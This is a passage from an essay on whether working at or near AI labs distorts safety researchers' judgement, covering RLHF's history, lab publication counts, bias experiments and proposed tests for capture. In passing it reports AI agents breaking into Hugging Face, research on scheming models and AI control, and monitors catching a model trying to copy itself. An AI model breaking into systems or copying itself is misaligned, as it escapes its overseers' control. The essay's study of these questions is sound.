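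Ngo says the later steps mostly never happened, and that the RLHF papers look very much like what someone who only wanted more capable models would have written. Marks replies that testing the simple method first is good science, because if researchers had begun with debate and it had worked, they wouldn't have known whether the arguments between the models had helped or whether any human feedback would have worked as well.

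OpenAI applied RLHF to language models in a series of papers that ended with InstructGPT in early 2022, and ChatGPT followed that November. Christiano has since defended his work on the method. He thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it by supervised learning on good dialogues. He also argues that without RLHF people would have underestimated AI for longer, and that progress would have been faster and more abrupt once they realised their mistake.

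Oliver Habryka disputed this defence, and Ngo finds his reasons persuasive. Ngo's own main evidence is a comparison that OpenAI published with InstructGPT. OpenAI's labellers, who rated the models' answers, preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. If RLHF could make up for a hundredfold difference in size, supervised learning was probably a poor substitute for it.

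This reasoning holds only if the larger model had supervised training on good answers. OpenAI's sentence describes the model only as GPT-3, and Ngo infers the supervised training from a figure in the paper. If the larger model was GPT-3 without that training, it was a much weaker baseline, and the result is little evidence about RLHF's advantage over supervised learning.

Beth Barnes, who founded METR, also objected that InstructGPT was probably overfitted to the tastes of the labellers it had learned to please, so their ratings would exaggerate how much better it was for everybody else. Ngo first wrote that this didn't change his point much, but later conceded that it might greatly reduce the hundredfold figure. He still faults Christiano for helping to write a paper that reported an enormous effect from RLHF and then leaving that result out when assessing what RLHF had done.

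Ngo also mentions Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which gave disturbing replies in 2023. He says Sydney had no RLHF training, and he takes its behaviour as a sign that RLHF made ChatGPT pleasant to use. But the two chatbots differed in other ways too, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of RLHF.

Some evidence from the comments favours Christiano. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky had praised a follow-up RLHF paper on summarising text, because the researchers had foreseen that the method would break down under too much optimisation and had measured when it did. Ngo called this surprising and said it might move him a bit towards thinking that RLHF was a reasonable bet at the time and only looks bad in hindsight.

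A fair trial could settle how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's appeal. Researchers would train two versions of the same base model, one with RLHF and one with supervised learning alone, and spend the same amount on human labour for each. People who had no part in the training would use both versions without knowing which was which. The trial would need a base model and data like those OpenAI had in 2022, because either method may work better now than it did then.

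Even a clear result wouldn't show how much sooner powerful AI would arrive because of safety researchers, since that again depends on what others would have done without them. DeepMind and Anthropic were working on their own chatbots at about the same time, so if one researcher had refused to work on RLHF, progress might have been delayed very little. But Ngo points out that alignment researchers were also behind those chatbots, so the delay might have been much longer if the whole community had refused. One commenter estimated, without showing a calculation, that the community's total effect on the arrival of advanced AI was no more than two to four years. Whether that effect was harmful also depends on what people would have done with the extra time, and whether a later start would have made progress more abrupt.

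### Do the labs set the field's mood?

Habryka claims that the labs' incentives influence the field's outlook, particularly on how hard alignment is and whether the world is on track to build superintelligent systems safely. His claim rests on his estimate of the labs' share of the field's talent, which existing headcounts don't establish.

Selection alone could cause this, without anyone lying, because people who think superintelligence can be built safely are more likely to join a lab and stay there. Habryka suspects it might have been better if several existing fields had studied the risks on their own terms, because they would have been harder to sway, though their methods would probably have suited the subject less well. He has also suggested that AI safety needs something like journals, formal membership or courts so that the field can change its outlook deliberately.

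The rival explanation is that researchers became more hopeful because they saw how real models behaved. Fifteen years ago, they had to reason about advanced AI mostly in the abstract. In his reply to Ngo, Marks argues that things could have turned out worse. He says that today's models could cause a lot of havoc but mostly don't, that they reason in ordinary language people can monitor, and that they are useful for tasks nobody can score automatically, such as investigating how another AI system behaved. Ngo agrees that many things have gone much better than expected, but he attributes most of this to luck. He also thinks Christiano was right to predict that AI would improve more gradually than Yudkowsky expected.

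People with no ties to a lab can observe most of these things, so they are good reasons for anyone to be somewhat less worried, though they don't establish how much less. Researchers could respond to real evidence and still become more hopeful than it justifies, in which case both explanations would be partly true.

Habryka's claim is plausible but unproven. Much of the news in 2026 was bad, which allows a rough test of the claim's strongest version, that the mood depends only on the labs' incentives. If that were true, researchers close to the labs should have stayed calm after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But Christiano raised his estimate of the risk of an AI takeover after joining OpenAI's board, and Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a public warning. This counts against the strongest version, though a few prominent people aren't a sample of the field. MIRI's continued pessimism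 doesn't show what everyone would think without the labs either. Its researchers have few ties to labs, but they started from different theories and belong to an organisation known for pessimism.

### What the labs publish

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, reviewed the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and a large archive of research papers for work relevant to developing AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They included a paper if it appeared on a company's site or if its first author worked at one of the companies. They found 80 papers and assigned each to the topic that fit it best.

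| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback, including RLHF | 31 |
| Interpretability | 19 |
| Reliable behaviour in unusual situations or under attack | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 |
| Tendencies to seek power | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| New designs that would be safe from the start | 2 |
| Removing dangerous knowledge from models | 2 |
| Deliberately building models with faults, in order to study them | 1 |
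| Risks from AI systems interacting | 0 |
| Control of models that may be working against their developers | 0 |

Human feedback and interpretability account for 50 of the 80 papers. Delaney and colleagues also considered whether research on each topic would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. Human feedback does well on all three, especially usefulness. But a company that deliberately builds a deceptive model may alarm the public and give regulators a reason to act. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to have little incentive to take up three topics: deliberately faulty models, interactions between AI systems, and new designs that are safe from the start. They suggested that these topics might progress slowly without support from governments, philanthropists or universities.

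Commercial incentives don't explain the whole list. Few customers notice interpretability research, and its economic benefits are indirect. Anthropic wrote 12 of the papers on it, and Delaney and colleagues think this may reflect the company's history and values. The topics with no papers are also less neglected than the counts suggest. DeepMind had done relevant work on interactions between AI systems, but the review's search rules excluded it. The review also couldn't include unpublished research, and labs have good reasons to keep some of it private, such as to avoid helping people get around their safeguards.

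The lack of papers on control shows that outsiders can start a line of research without the labs. Redwood Research developed the idea, and Delaney and colleagues expected labs to take it up if outsiders showed it was promising.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) gives a broader count, comparing generative AI papers from five companies and six leading American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. Most of the papers came from OpenAlex, an open research database, and the study added work from OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites. If half of a paper's authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half the paper and half its citations.

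| Source of papers | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, including DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |
| All five companies | 1,527 | 119,845 | 78 |
| All six universities | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |

The companies produced about 30% of these papers and received about 60% of the citations. The table covers all generative AI research. Strauss and colleagues also used one of OpenAI's models to help pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, a broader category than Delaney and colleagues used. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this work than any of the six universities.

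The true gap is probably wider, because the InstructGPT paper is missing from the data. It has about 13,000 citations, which would have raised OpenAI's total by nearly three-quarters, so a single paper can change these totals a lot.

The companies' safety research was mostly about aligning and testing models before release, while universities did much more of the work on ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risks in everyday use. They found 53 university papers and 8 company papers on misinformation and similar abuses, and 53 university papers and 9 company papers on medical settings. The numbers were much closer for factual and coding errors, which annoy customers, with 28 university papers and 24 company papers. Universities published more than twice as many papers overall, so these errors were the subject of a larger share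 of the companies' papers.

This pattern fits commercial incentives, but the universities paid little attention to everyday risks either. The topics that Strauss and colleagues searched for made up 6% of university papers and 4% of company papers. Their keywords for effects on behaviour included "addictive" and "persuasive" but no word for companionship or emotional attachment, so the search could easily miss research on people who form relationships with chatbots.

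Strauss and colleagues blame the safety community as well as commerce. They argue that its concern with existential risk led companies to treat the model itself as the source of danger and to neglect how people use it. If they are right, some of what looks like the labs' influence on safety research began as the safety community's influence on the labs. Strauss and colleagues also advocate for companies to give outsiders more data about AI systems in use. That doesn't make their counts wrong, but the counts alone can't show why the companies chose their topics.

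### Why citations don't show distortion

A researcher may cite a paper because she used its method, built on its results or disagreed with it. When the labs receive most of the citations, many other researchers are probably working on questions the labs chose, with methods the labs developed, which gives the labs influence over the research agenda. This influence doesn't mean that the labs' answers are wrong, since a sound paper on a commercially useful question can attract as many citations as a flawed one. The labs' large models, big research teams and famous products also help their papers get noticed.

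A research agenda can mislead people even if every paper is accurate. A government adviser who read all 80 papers in the review by Delaney and colleagues would learn a lot about training models with human feedback, but almost nothing about what could happen when thousands of AI agents from different companies interact. She might conclude that these interactions are a minor problem, although she read no such claim in any of the papers.

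Influence over the agenda isn't necessarily capture either. The labs may have chosen some topics because they were the most important or the easiest to make progress on, and outsiders may have taken them up for the same reasons. A case for capture would need evidence that researchers gave up questions they considered more important because they wanted a lab's money, access or jobs.

Showing that the labs had distorted their findings would take different evidence. Independent researchers would need to repeat the labs' studies and find that the errors tended to favour the companies, or compare the published results with results the labs withheld. Such comparisons may be getting harder. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that both companies and universities published less AI research in 2024 than in 2023. The drop was especially steep at Google DeepMind, which may be holding back research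 to protect its competitive position.

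## Does working closely with a lab distort judgement, or does keeping away distort it more?

A lab can set much of the field's agenda without affecting how any researcher weighs evidence. Experimenters can test whether close ties also change people's judgement by assigning people to a side and seeing how their beliefs change. They have done this with students, auditors and paid volunteers, but apparently never with AI safety researchers. The evidence on AI safety researchers is mostly what they say about themselves, and they disagree about whether closeness or distance does more harm.

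### Experiments on taking sides

Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, gave pairs of students the file of a lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist demanded $100,000 from a car driver. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and they tried to agree on a settlement. Before negotiating, each privately guessed what a real judge had awarded after reading the same file, and a close guess earned a bonus. Some pairs learned their roles before reading the file and others afterwards.

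When students knew their side from the start, the motorcyclists' guesses were about $18,500 higher on average than the drivers', and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their side after reading, the gap was about $7,000 and only 6% failed. Everyone had read the same pages and could earn money by being accurate, so the students who already had a side had probably interpreted the file in favour of that side. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997), a review of this and related experiments, also concludes that the bias comes from selective evaluation of information.

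For a researcher who joins a lab, it matters when she forms her opinions. Those she formed years earlier are like the opinions of participants who read the file before learning their roles, but she will read the lab's incident reports as an employee. The experiment applies equally to the lab's opponents, because both the motorcyclists and the drivers had a side. Someone who campaigns against AI development will read the same incident reports hoping to find something different.

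*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) begins with a study of 139 professional auditors from one of America's four biggest accounting firms. The auditors read five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half that they worked for a potential outside investor. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. This difference appeared even though the consent form's title included the words "Auditor independence and bias" and the auditors had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after a criminal conviction.

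In a second experiment, 112 volunteers worked in groups of four, with a buyer and a seller of a company and an adviser to each. The advisers first gave their clients a public opinion of the company's value. Each adviser then wrote a valuation that only the experimenter would see, and earned extra money if it was close to a panel of professors' valuation, which was $14 million. In these private valuations, the sellers' advisers put the company's value at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers put it at $9.8 million. The advisers had nothing to gain by slanting these figures, so they probably believed them.

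The advisers knew their roles had affected them, but they underestimated how much. Buyers' advisers thought their estimates were about $130,000 too low, but they were $4.2 million below the professors' figure. In a third experiment with the same company, 57% of advisers bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% were.

Neither the type of pay (a fixed fee, a share of the client's gains or a chance of future business) nor a few minutes of friendly conversation with the client beforehand clearly changed the advisers' private valuations. Moore and colleagues suggest that answering to somebody with a known preference affects private beliefs more than money does. But each combination of role and pay contained only about nine advisers, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of money. A chat about hobbies is also a poor test of how years of friendship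 affect judgement.

An evaluator whom a lab pays to test its models is in much the same position as the auditors. The resemblance is weaker for a safety researcher on a lab's staff. The advisers had to argue for one side and then become neutral within the hour, whereas a lab may employ a researcher specifically to find faults in its models. If she sees herself as the models' critic, her role could bias her against them, but it could still bias her in the lab's favour on other questions, such as whether the company should be building such models at all.

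These experiments also lasted less than a day. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) proposes a theory of "moral seduction" to explain why professionals are often unaware of how far conflicts of interest have compromised them. Moral seduction is closer to what people fear at labs, but much harder to test in an experiment.

### Patent examiners and their future employers

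Evidence from real careers comes from US patent examiners, who often leave after a few years for better-paid work at law firms that file patents. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) linked just over a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and the firms that later hired those examiners. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to their future employers, a difference of about 8.5 to 12 percentage points in the grant rate.

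An examiner might simply have liked a firm's work, approved more of it and then gone to work there. Several findings make that explanation less likely:

- Examiners were also more generous to firms that didn't hire them but were in the same postal district as the one that did. They may have hoped for a job in that area without knowing who would offer one.
- The favouritism was stronger in years when firms were hiring and weaker in recessions.
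- Examiners who later left for law firms granted more patents to firms near their old universities, where they were likelier to end up working. Examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no such pattern.
- Patents granted to a future employer went on to receive 21% to 27% fewer citations, which suggests that weaker inventions were getting through.

The patent office assigns applications to examiners almost at random within each technical speciality, so the examiners couldn't have picked out a favoured firm's best applications.

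The closest parallel in AI is an outside evaluator who wants a job at the lab whose models she tests. The difference in pay may be even more tempting for her. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the average stipend for a doctoral student in computer science is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. But the patent study measured decisions rather than beliefs, so an examiner could have favoured a firm knowingly. Nobody could currently repeat the study on AI evaluators, because there are few labs, few evaluations and no random allocation.

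Other professions show weaker effects or different ones. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite research on bank examiners that tended not to find capture. They also cite a study which found that law firms defending companies against the US financial regulator preferred to hire its harsher prosecutors. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) describes effects that vary by agency. Employers' hiring preferences could explain some of the variation. The hope of a job at a lab will make evaluators stricter if labs hire those who find the most serious faults, and more lenient if labs hire those who cause the least trouble.

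The prospect of a good law firm job later may attract talented people to the patent office and make them work harder. Tabakovic and Wollmann can't tell from their data whether this benefit outweighs the bias, so they don't conclude that governments should stop examiners from taking those jobs.

### What researchers say happened to them

In his history of the labs, Richard Ngo says that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. He now describes himself as "flinching away" from the possibility that he could no longer take Sam Altman at his word when Altman argued that faster progress in algorithms would help safety. He gave up that trust only when he heard of Altman's plans for new chip factories, which shocked him because they contradicted Altman's argument more completely than he had been able to imagine.

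In the comments on *What just happened?*, Jan Kulveit describes something similar happening to the whole field. He thinks status, money and power create an "epistemic distortion field", in which people find reasons why what they are already doing is harmless or even helpful. In his account, people's beliefs shift until the well-paid choice seems acceptable, and hardly anyone decides to endanger the world for a salary. He says intelligence doesn't protect them, because clever people produce cleverer justifications. His own research group in Prague decided in 2023 not to publish some ideas for making language models more capable, and for the next few years it had trouble keeping staff and raising money. He is therefore mostly describing other people's thinking, and his own group was worse off for choosing differently.

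Geoffrey Irving later left the labs for the British government's AI Security Institute. In a statement that Ngo quotes, Irving says safety work in labs both improves safety and speeds up AI. He had hoped the benefits outweighed the risks, and he still thinks the arguments for this are correct in many cases, but he found them "uneasy to live in day to day". Motivated reasoning should have relieved that unease by making the arguments feel more convincing, but apparently it didn't remove it completely. His unease doesn't show that the arguments were wrong.

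Before Joseph Carlsmith joined Anthropic to help design the character of its model, Claude, he wrote about what he expected in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. One attraction of the job was direct contact with the way labs develop AI, after years of writing about it from further away. He worried that the company might be something of an echo chamber, that a large salary and shares could influence him, and that he might find it harder to speak freely. He planned to stay in touch with people who hold other views and to keep his spending low enough that he could comfortably leave. He and Anthropic agreed that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there, and he said he would regard losing the freedom to write as a strong reason to leave.

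Carlsmith also recorded where he disagreed with his new colleagues. He was much more worried than most of them about AI systems acting against their makers' intentions, and thought he might favour stronger regulation than the company did. But he refused to promise that his opinions would never move towards theirs, because he had no strong reason yet to distrust conclusions he might reach later. He already believed that Anthropic probably did more good than harm, so a favourable opinion of the company later would not by itself mean that his view had changed.

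Such accounts can show that a process happens to somebody. Ngo's is valuable because it is embarrassing and specific, and because he identifies the fact that changed his mind. But these accounts are weak evidence of how common the process is, since people who leave a lab unhappy have more reason to publish a confession than people who stay and feel they have learned a great deal. Ngo points out that when he wrote his essay, no Anthropic employee had publicly resigned over the company's decision to build models at the leading edge of the field. He thinks staff had got used to the change by small steps, but they may equally have been persuaded by argument.

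Ngo now has different friends and ambitions, which could also influence how he remembers his time at OpenAI, just as OpenAI once influenced how he saw Altman. The advisers in the valuation experiments could tell which way their role had biased them but badly underestimated by how much. If researchers are like them, their accounts are a better guide to the direction of a bias than to its size.

### The case for arguing with insiders

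Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research thinks that working with lab staff has improved his judgement. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (2025), he divides people worried about AI into radicals, who campaign for costly restrictions on its development, and moderates, who look for fairly cheap safety measures that companies might adopt. He counts MIRI and PauseAI as radicals and himself as a moderate.

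He bases his argument on his audience. He spends much of his time trying to persuade employees of AI companies, who know the technology and their own workplaces well. If he bluffs, they notice and think less of him. They can challenge a weak step in his reasoning, and he can then look for better evidence. They often teach him something. Because he asks for specific measures, he also finds out whether people who agree with him will act.

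A campaigner talks mainly to politicians and the public, who know less about AI and have little time. She has to attract attention, may have to avoid offending her allies, and rarely hears a detailed technical objection. Shlegeris says many campaigners he knows have become careless thinkers who repeat their own side's slogans.

He concedes that moderates can end up too friendly to AI companies, and that working inside one carries substantial risks for a person's judgement, though Redwood is outside the labs. He also doesn't claim that having better-informed conversations makes the moderates' strategy right. He is familiar with the companies but doesn't admire them, and describes them as full of intelligent people, many of them well-meaning, who are "thoughtlessly lumbering towards the destruction of the world". But his evidence that the conversations have kept his thinking sharp is his own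 impression, which has the same weakness as Ngo's confession.

One commenter compared the argument to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Physicists also have an informed audience and get their errors corrected, but that is no reason to do physics if the urgent question is how to govern AI. The moderates ask which cheap measures a company could adopt, which is an easier question than the radicals' question of how to change the way the world governs AI. A commenter who had denied that the two groups were asking different questions conceded that this was about half wrong, but maintained that many of their questions overlap, such as how fast AI will improve and why it is dangerous.

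The benefit also depends on which errors the audience wants to correct. A lab's engineer will quickly point out that a critic has misunderstood its monitoring system, but he has less reason to object if the critic gives the system too much credit. An outsider who tests all her arguments on such people will correct her unfair criticisms but not her undeserved praise. Lab staff who are pressing for more caution would correct both kinds of error, and they are the people Shlegeris is most likely to meet.

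Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI objected more harshly, asking how moderates at Open Philanthropy had come to believe forecasts that he thinks look absurd in hindsight. These included a 2020 report that compared AI with biological brains and put the median date for human-level AI at about 2050, and a report by Carlsmith that estimated the risk of catastrophe at 5%. In Yudkowsky's view, people in that circle chose conclusions that sounded reasonable to their friends, though how reasonable a conclusion sounded had no effect on what happened.

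Some commenters distinguished moderate beliefs from moderate strategies. Someone can think disaster is likely and still spend her time proposing cheap safeguards. Shlegeris's argument concerns moderate strategies, and its defenders also said the label "moderate" didn't fit the Open Philanthropy researchers of 2020. Others disputed whether the mistakes had been obvious at the time, since people who have learned the answer easily forget how uncertain they were.

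Shlegeris and another commenter also corrected Yudkowsky on the date of the first report and on what Carlsmith had written about the incentives to build dangerous systems, and Yudkowsky accepted both corrections. Shlegeris values this kind of correction, but here it happened on a public forum and the person corrected was a radical. A campaigner who regularly argues on such forums can get some of the same benefit without working with a lab.

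### Does friendship make harm harder to see?

Another commenter accepted Shlegeris's point about informed audiences but thought he had left out the main drawback. The better we know people and the more we like them, the more uncomfortable it is to believe that their work harms the world. The commenter suspected that this discomfort contributes more to regulatory capture than the hope of an industry job does.

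The commenter drew a parallel with US Supreme Court justices. Republican appointees tend to move left as they age, and one suggested reason is that they want to fit in at Washington parties. The example is appealing because justices have jobs for life and don't depend on their friends for money, but it is weak because decades of new cases and arguments could also have changed their minds.

The reply was that moderates mostly deal with the labs' safety researchers, who generally aren't doing anything harmful. Those researchers might have a weaker, indirect effect on moderates if they had become too comfortable with their employers and passed that attitude on. The first commenter called this a fair point.

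Treating friendships with a lab's safety staff as less risky than friendships with its product staff is fair only if safety research at labs is harmless, which is disputed. Ngo complains that people with safety in their job titles helped make AI more powerful. If he is right, friendships with safety staff matter most, because their work is what an outside researcher will find hardest to judge impartially. If he is wrong, those friendships may distort a researcher's judgement very little, and a friend in charge of product launches is the greater concern.

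### What people miss from a distance

The most obvious drawback of keeping away is lack of information, as Ngo found when better-informed readers corrected him about Dario Amodei. Shlegeris says that radicals tend to see AI companies as faceless villains and take little interest in how office politics differs between companies, although office politics can decide whether a safety measure survives. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to join a company to study the best models. But some company employees told Transformer that they had little more access than academics.

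Researchers who keep away from labs can also be rewarded for raising alarm. In 2025 a group of researchers criticised studies of scheming by AI models. They compared these studies with 1970s research on teaching language to apes, in which scientists read too much into the animals' signs. The critics argued that people who already fear rogue AI may be too quick to see it, especially when a small, overlapping set of authors writes most of the papers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so over-interpretation cannot explain all such reports, but the criticism could still be right about particular experiments. It also applies to lab employees, who wrote some of the best-known papers of this kind.

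People at labs face the opposite pressure when they want to publish. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who read drafts for anything unflattering. Most comments from outside the research team concerned how a paper would look, and some researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to get approved. A former researcher also said that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its dangers. These are anonymous accounts of one company, but they describe a review process that outside researchers don't face.

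Researchers outside the labs still have to please one another. Since January 2024, the article says, Coefficient Giving alone has put more than $205 million into work on the transition to advanced AI. (Transformer says Coefficient Giving is its main funder.) Many researchers in the San Francisco area have friends, partners and former colleagues both at labs and among the funders. In a community this small, a few people's opinions can spread quickly without many others checking them. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for one kind of interpretability research "misguided" and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers close to them. If he is right, researchers can adopt a lab's priorities without working closely with it.

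Junior researchers may defer without knowing the reasons behind the work they copy. A commenter on *What just happened?* thought this had happened with AI control. Redwood had chosen it for reasons that depended on its own skills and the situation at the time. The commenter said many newcomers took it up without understanding those reasons and partly wasted their effort. In the commenter's view, small grants and training programmes had pushed them to start experiments within days, when several weeks of reading would have served them better.

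Radicals have the same problem. In the argument over Yudkowsky's objection, one commenter worried about readers who had made no forecast of their own and then heard a confident person say the answer had been obvious all along. Such readers may falsely remember having known it, and become more pessimistic about AI without having learned anything new.

Academics have complained about this insularity for years. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in the usual machine-learning venues: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy. University researchers who study language complain that newcomers to interpretability keep reinventing existing methods. A safety researcher who never submits work to strangers will miss errors that her friends also make.

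Safety researchers reasonably answer that peer review is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months in frontier AI is like three years elsewhere. Peer review in computer science has also got worse, with some overworked reviewers handing the job to ChatGPT.

Distance from the subject didn't make academics good judges of it either. Krueger says most of them dismissed research on AI alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. They had no lab salary to protect and no friends in the safety community to please, yet most of them failed to take seriously a problem that their departments now compete to study.

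### Which errors each position invites

| Position | Errors it invites | Errors it helps to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Employee of a lab | Trusting its leaders too much; doubting too little whether the company should exist; dropping research that it won't publish | Mistakes about how models and safeguards work |
| Outside researcher who works with lab staff | Keeping to questions that insiders find reasonable; excusing friends; going easy on a possible employer | Weak technical arguments; treating all labs alike |
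| Campaigner against the labs | Reading ambiguous results as alarming; repeating slogans; missing real improvements | Leaving a lab's basic plan unquestioned |
| Academic far from both | Dismissing unfamiliar risks; working with old models and old information | Errors that everyone in the safety community shares |

Nobody has measured whether people close to labs or far from them judge AI risk more accurately, and past forecasts don't clearly favour either group. The Open Philanthropy report's estimate of about 2050 for transformative AI now looks late to many people in the field. But Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI for years, did better than Yudkowsky at predicting how gradually AI would improve.

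The experiments support only the conclusion that having a side biases people's private beliefs, even when they are paid to be accurate, and that people underestimate this bias. An employee with shares in a lab has a side, and so does the director of a campaign to close it. An outside researcher with secure funding from elsewhere and no wish to work at a lab is less attached to either side, but she still needs information from the lab and someone there who will tell her when she is wrong.

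Working closely with a lab is therefore most useful for questions that insiders can check, such as whether a monitoring system would catch a model that tried to copy itself. Insiders' judgement is least trustworthy on whether the lab should train its next model, because the answer affects everyone who works there and no colleague can prove it wrong. Ngo's mistake about Altman concerned this second kind of question, and he made it even though he knew the company well and had heard the argument in person.

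## How can one test whether a researcher's views have been captured?

Researchers may speak more warmly of a lab after they join it. That alone is weak evidence of capture, because someone who had learned something reassuring would do the same. One can use Bayes' rule to calculate how weak it is. The figures in this example are illustrative.

An observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a lab will capture a particular new employee, and a 70% chance that she will only learn from what she sees there. He expects her to become friendlier to the lab with probability 0.6 if it captures her, and with probability 0.3 if she only learns. She does become friendlier. The probability of capture is now:

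(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.39 = 46%

The observer should still think it slightly more likely that she has learned something than that she has been captured. A more specific sign would be stronger evidence, such as her excusing conduct at her own lab that she condemns at a rival. If the probability of her doing this is 0.5 under capture and 0.05 under learning, seeing it would raise the original 30% probability of capture to 81%. The double standard is stronger evidence because it is ten times as likely under capture as under learning, while the friendlier view is only twice as likely.

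If he looks for the double standard and doesn't find it, that is evidence too, and would lower his estimate from 30% to 18%. If she had already become friendlier, it would lower his estimate from 46% to 31%, about where he started.

Nobody knows the true probabilities, and the example leaves out selection and self-censorship, which can also make researchers sound friendlier. But it shows that a useful test needs a result that is common under capture and rare under learning. There are at least six ways to look for one.

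### Timing

An investigator can compare dated lists of a researcher's statements, her ties to a lab, and new evidence such as test results or incidents. Her views should shift when her ties change if money is changing them, and when new evidence comes to light if evidence is. Her statements may be public, but the dates of job offers and grant applications usually aren't, so she or the lab would have to supply them.

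Most researchers' records are too short to support a firm conclusion on their own, but combining them might. Suppose 20 researchers each received a job offer from a lab during the same two years, and we find the month in which each one's views moved furthest towards that lab. If offers had no effect, that month would fall within the three months after the offer for about an eighth of the researchers, or two or three people. Six or more would do so by chance only about 3% of the time. There is similar evidence from patent examiners, who favoured their future employers more when firms were hiring.

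The main confounder is that a new job brings a salary and inside information at the same time. The weeks between accepting an offer and starting work help to separate the two, because the researcher has a stake in the lab but hasn't seen its confidential documents. The end of the restrictions on Anthropic employees' shares in spring 2027 offers another test, because the change itself won't give them new information about safety. If holding shares keeps people quiet, the company's staff should become more critical after they can sell.

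Old statements about the labs are scarce. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo recalls that before ChatGPT there were very few discussions of the community's reluctance to criticise AI companies. Forum votes might help fill the gap, since Ngo's own vote against a critical post recorded an attitude he had forgotten. If he voted before joining OpenAI in 2021, his salary there can't explain the vote, though hope of a job might. With users' permission, a forum could compare many such votes from before and after the voters took jobs at labs.

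If a researcher's views don't shift around the dates of offers and grants, money probably didn't change them suddenly. But friendships could still have changed them too gradually for the shift to show up around any particular date.

### Swapping the names of the labs

An investigator could test for double standards by writing a short account of a lab releasing a model before finishing the safety tests it had promised. In a group of Anthropic employees, a randomly chosen half would read that the lab was Anthropic, and the other half would read that it was OpenAI. Everyone would rate how serious the breach was.

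The labs have different records, so some difference in the ratings could be reasonable. People with no ties to either company should therefore rate the same two versions. If Anthropic's staff rated the breach 2 points less serious on a ten-point scale when Anthropic was responsible, and the outsiders rated it half a point less serious, reputation would explain half a point, leaving 1.5 points unexplained. Inside knowledge might explain some of the rest, so both versions should include all the facts that matter to the judgement.

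This experiment measures a group's average bias. One person can't rate both versions without noticing the trick, so testing an individual means comparing her past statements about similar events, such as Anthropic dropping its pledge to pause and another lab weakening a commitment. Because real cases never match exactly, someone who hasn't seen her comments should decide beforehand which cases are similar enough to compare.

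A researcher who treats her employer and its rivals alike may still be too lenient towards the whole industry. A third version of the account, about a chemical company that skipped its promised safety tests, could help reveal this.

### Cruxes written down in advance

A crux is a belief that, if proved false, would change a person's decision. Before joining a lab, a researcher could write down her cruxes for joining, what would show each one to be false, and a date for checking them. She would leave a copy with someone outside the company who would later judge the result. One crux might be that the lab will delay any model that fails a particular security test. If the lab released a model that had failed the test and she stayed without explaining why, the judge would have a clear discrepancy to ask about.

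Anthropic's pledge to pause can serve as a crux for people who never wrote down what would change their minds. Anyone who cited the pledge in 2023 as a reason to trust the company had less reason to trust it after February 2026, unless something else had changed to make up for the loss.

The main difficulty is that the world changes between the prediction and the check. In 2017 Rob Bensinger of MIRI predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five organisations would put more than a 10% chance on a disaster in which researchers fail to solve a technical safety problem and the future permanently loses much of its value. Bensinger (2021), in *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, reported that only 11 of the 19 relevant respondents (58%) gave an answer above 10% to a similar question. He thought opinions had probably shifted since 2017, but accepted that the result cast doubt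 on his original claim. Someone deceiving herself could give only the first explanation, though this would be harder if she had listed in advance which changes in the world would excuse a failed prediction.

A lab's confidentiality rules may also keep the judge from getting the information needed to decide. A researcher who keeps to her cruxes has followed her own standards, but those standards may have been easy to meet. To check for this, one of the lab's critics could read her list of cruxes before she starts and estimate how likely each one is to fail.

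### Anonymous and signed opinions

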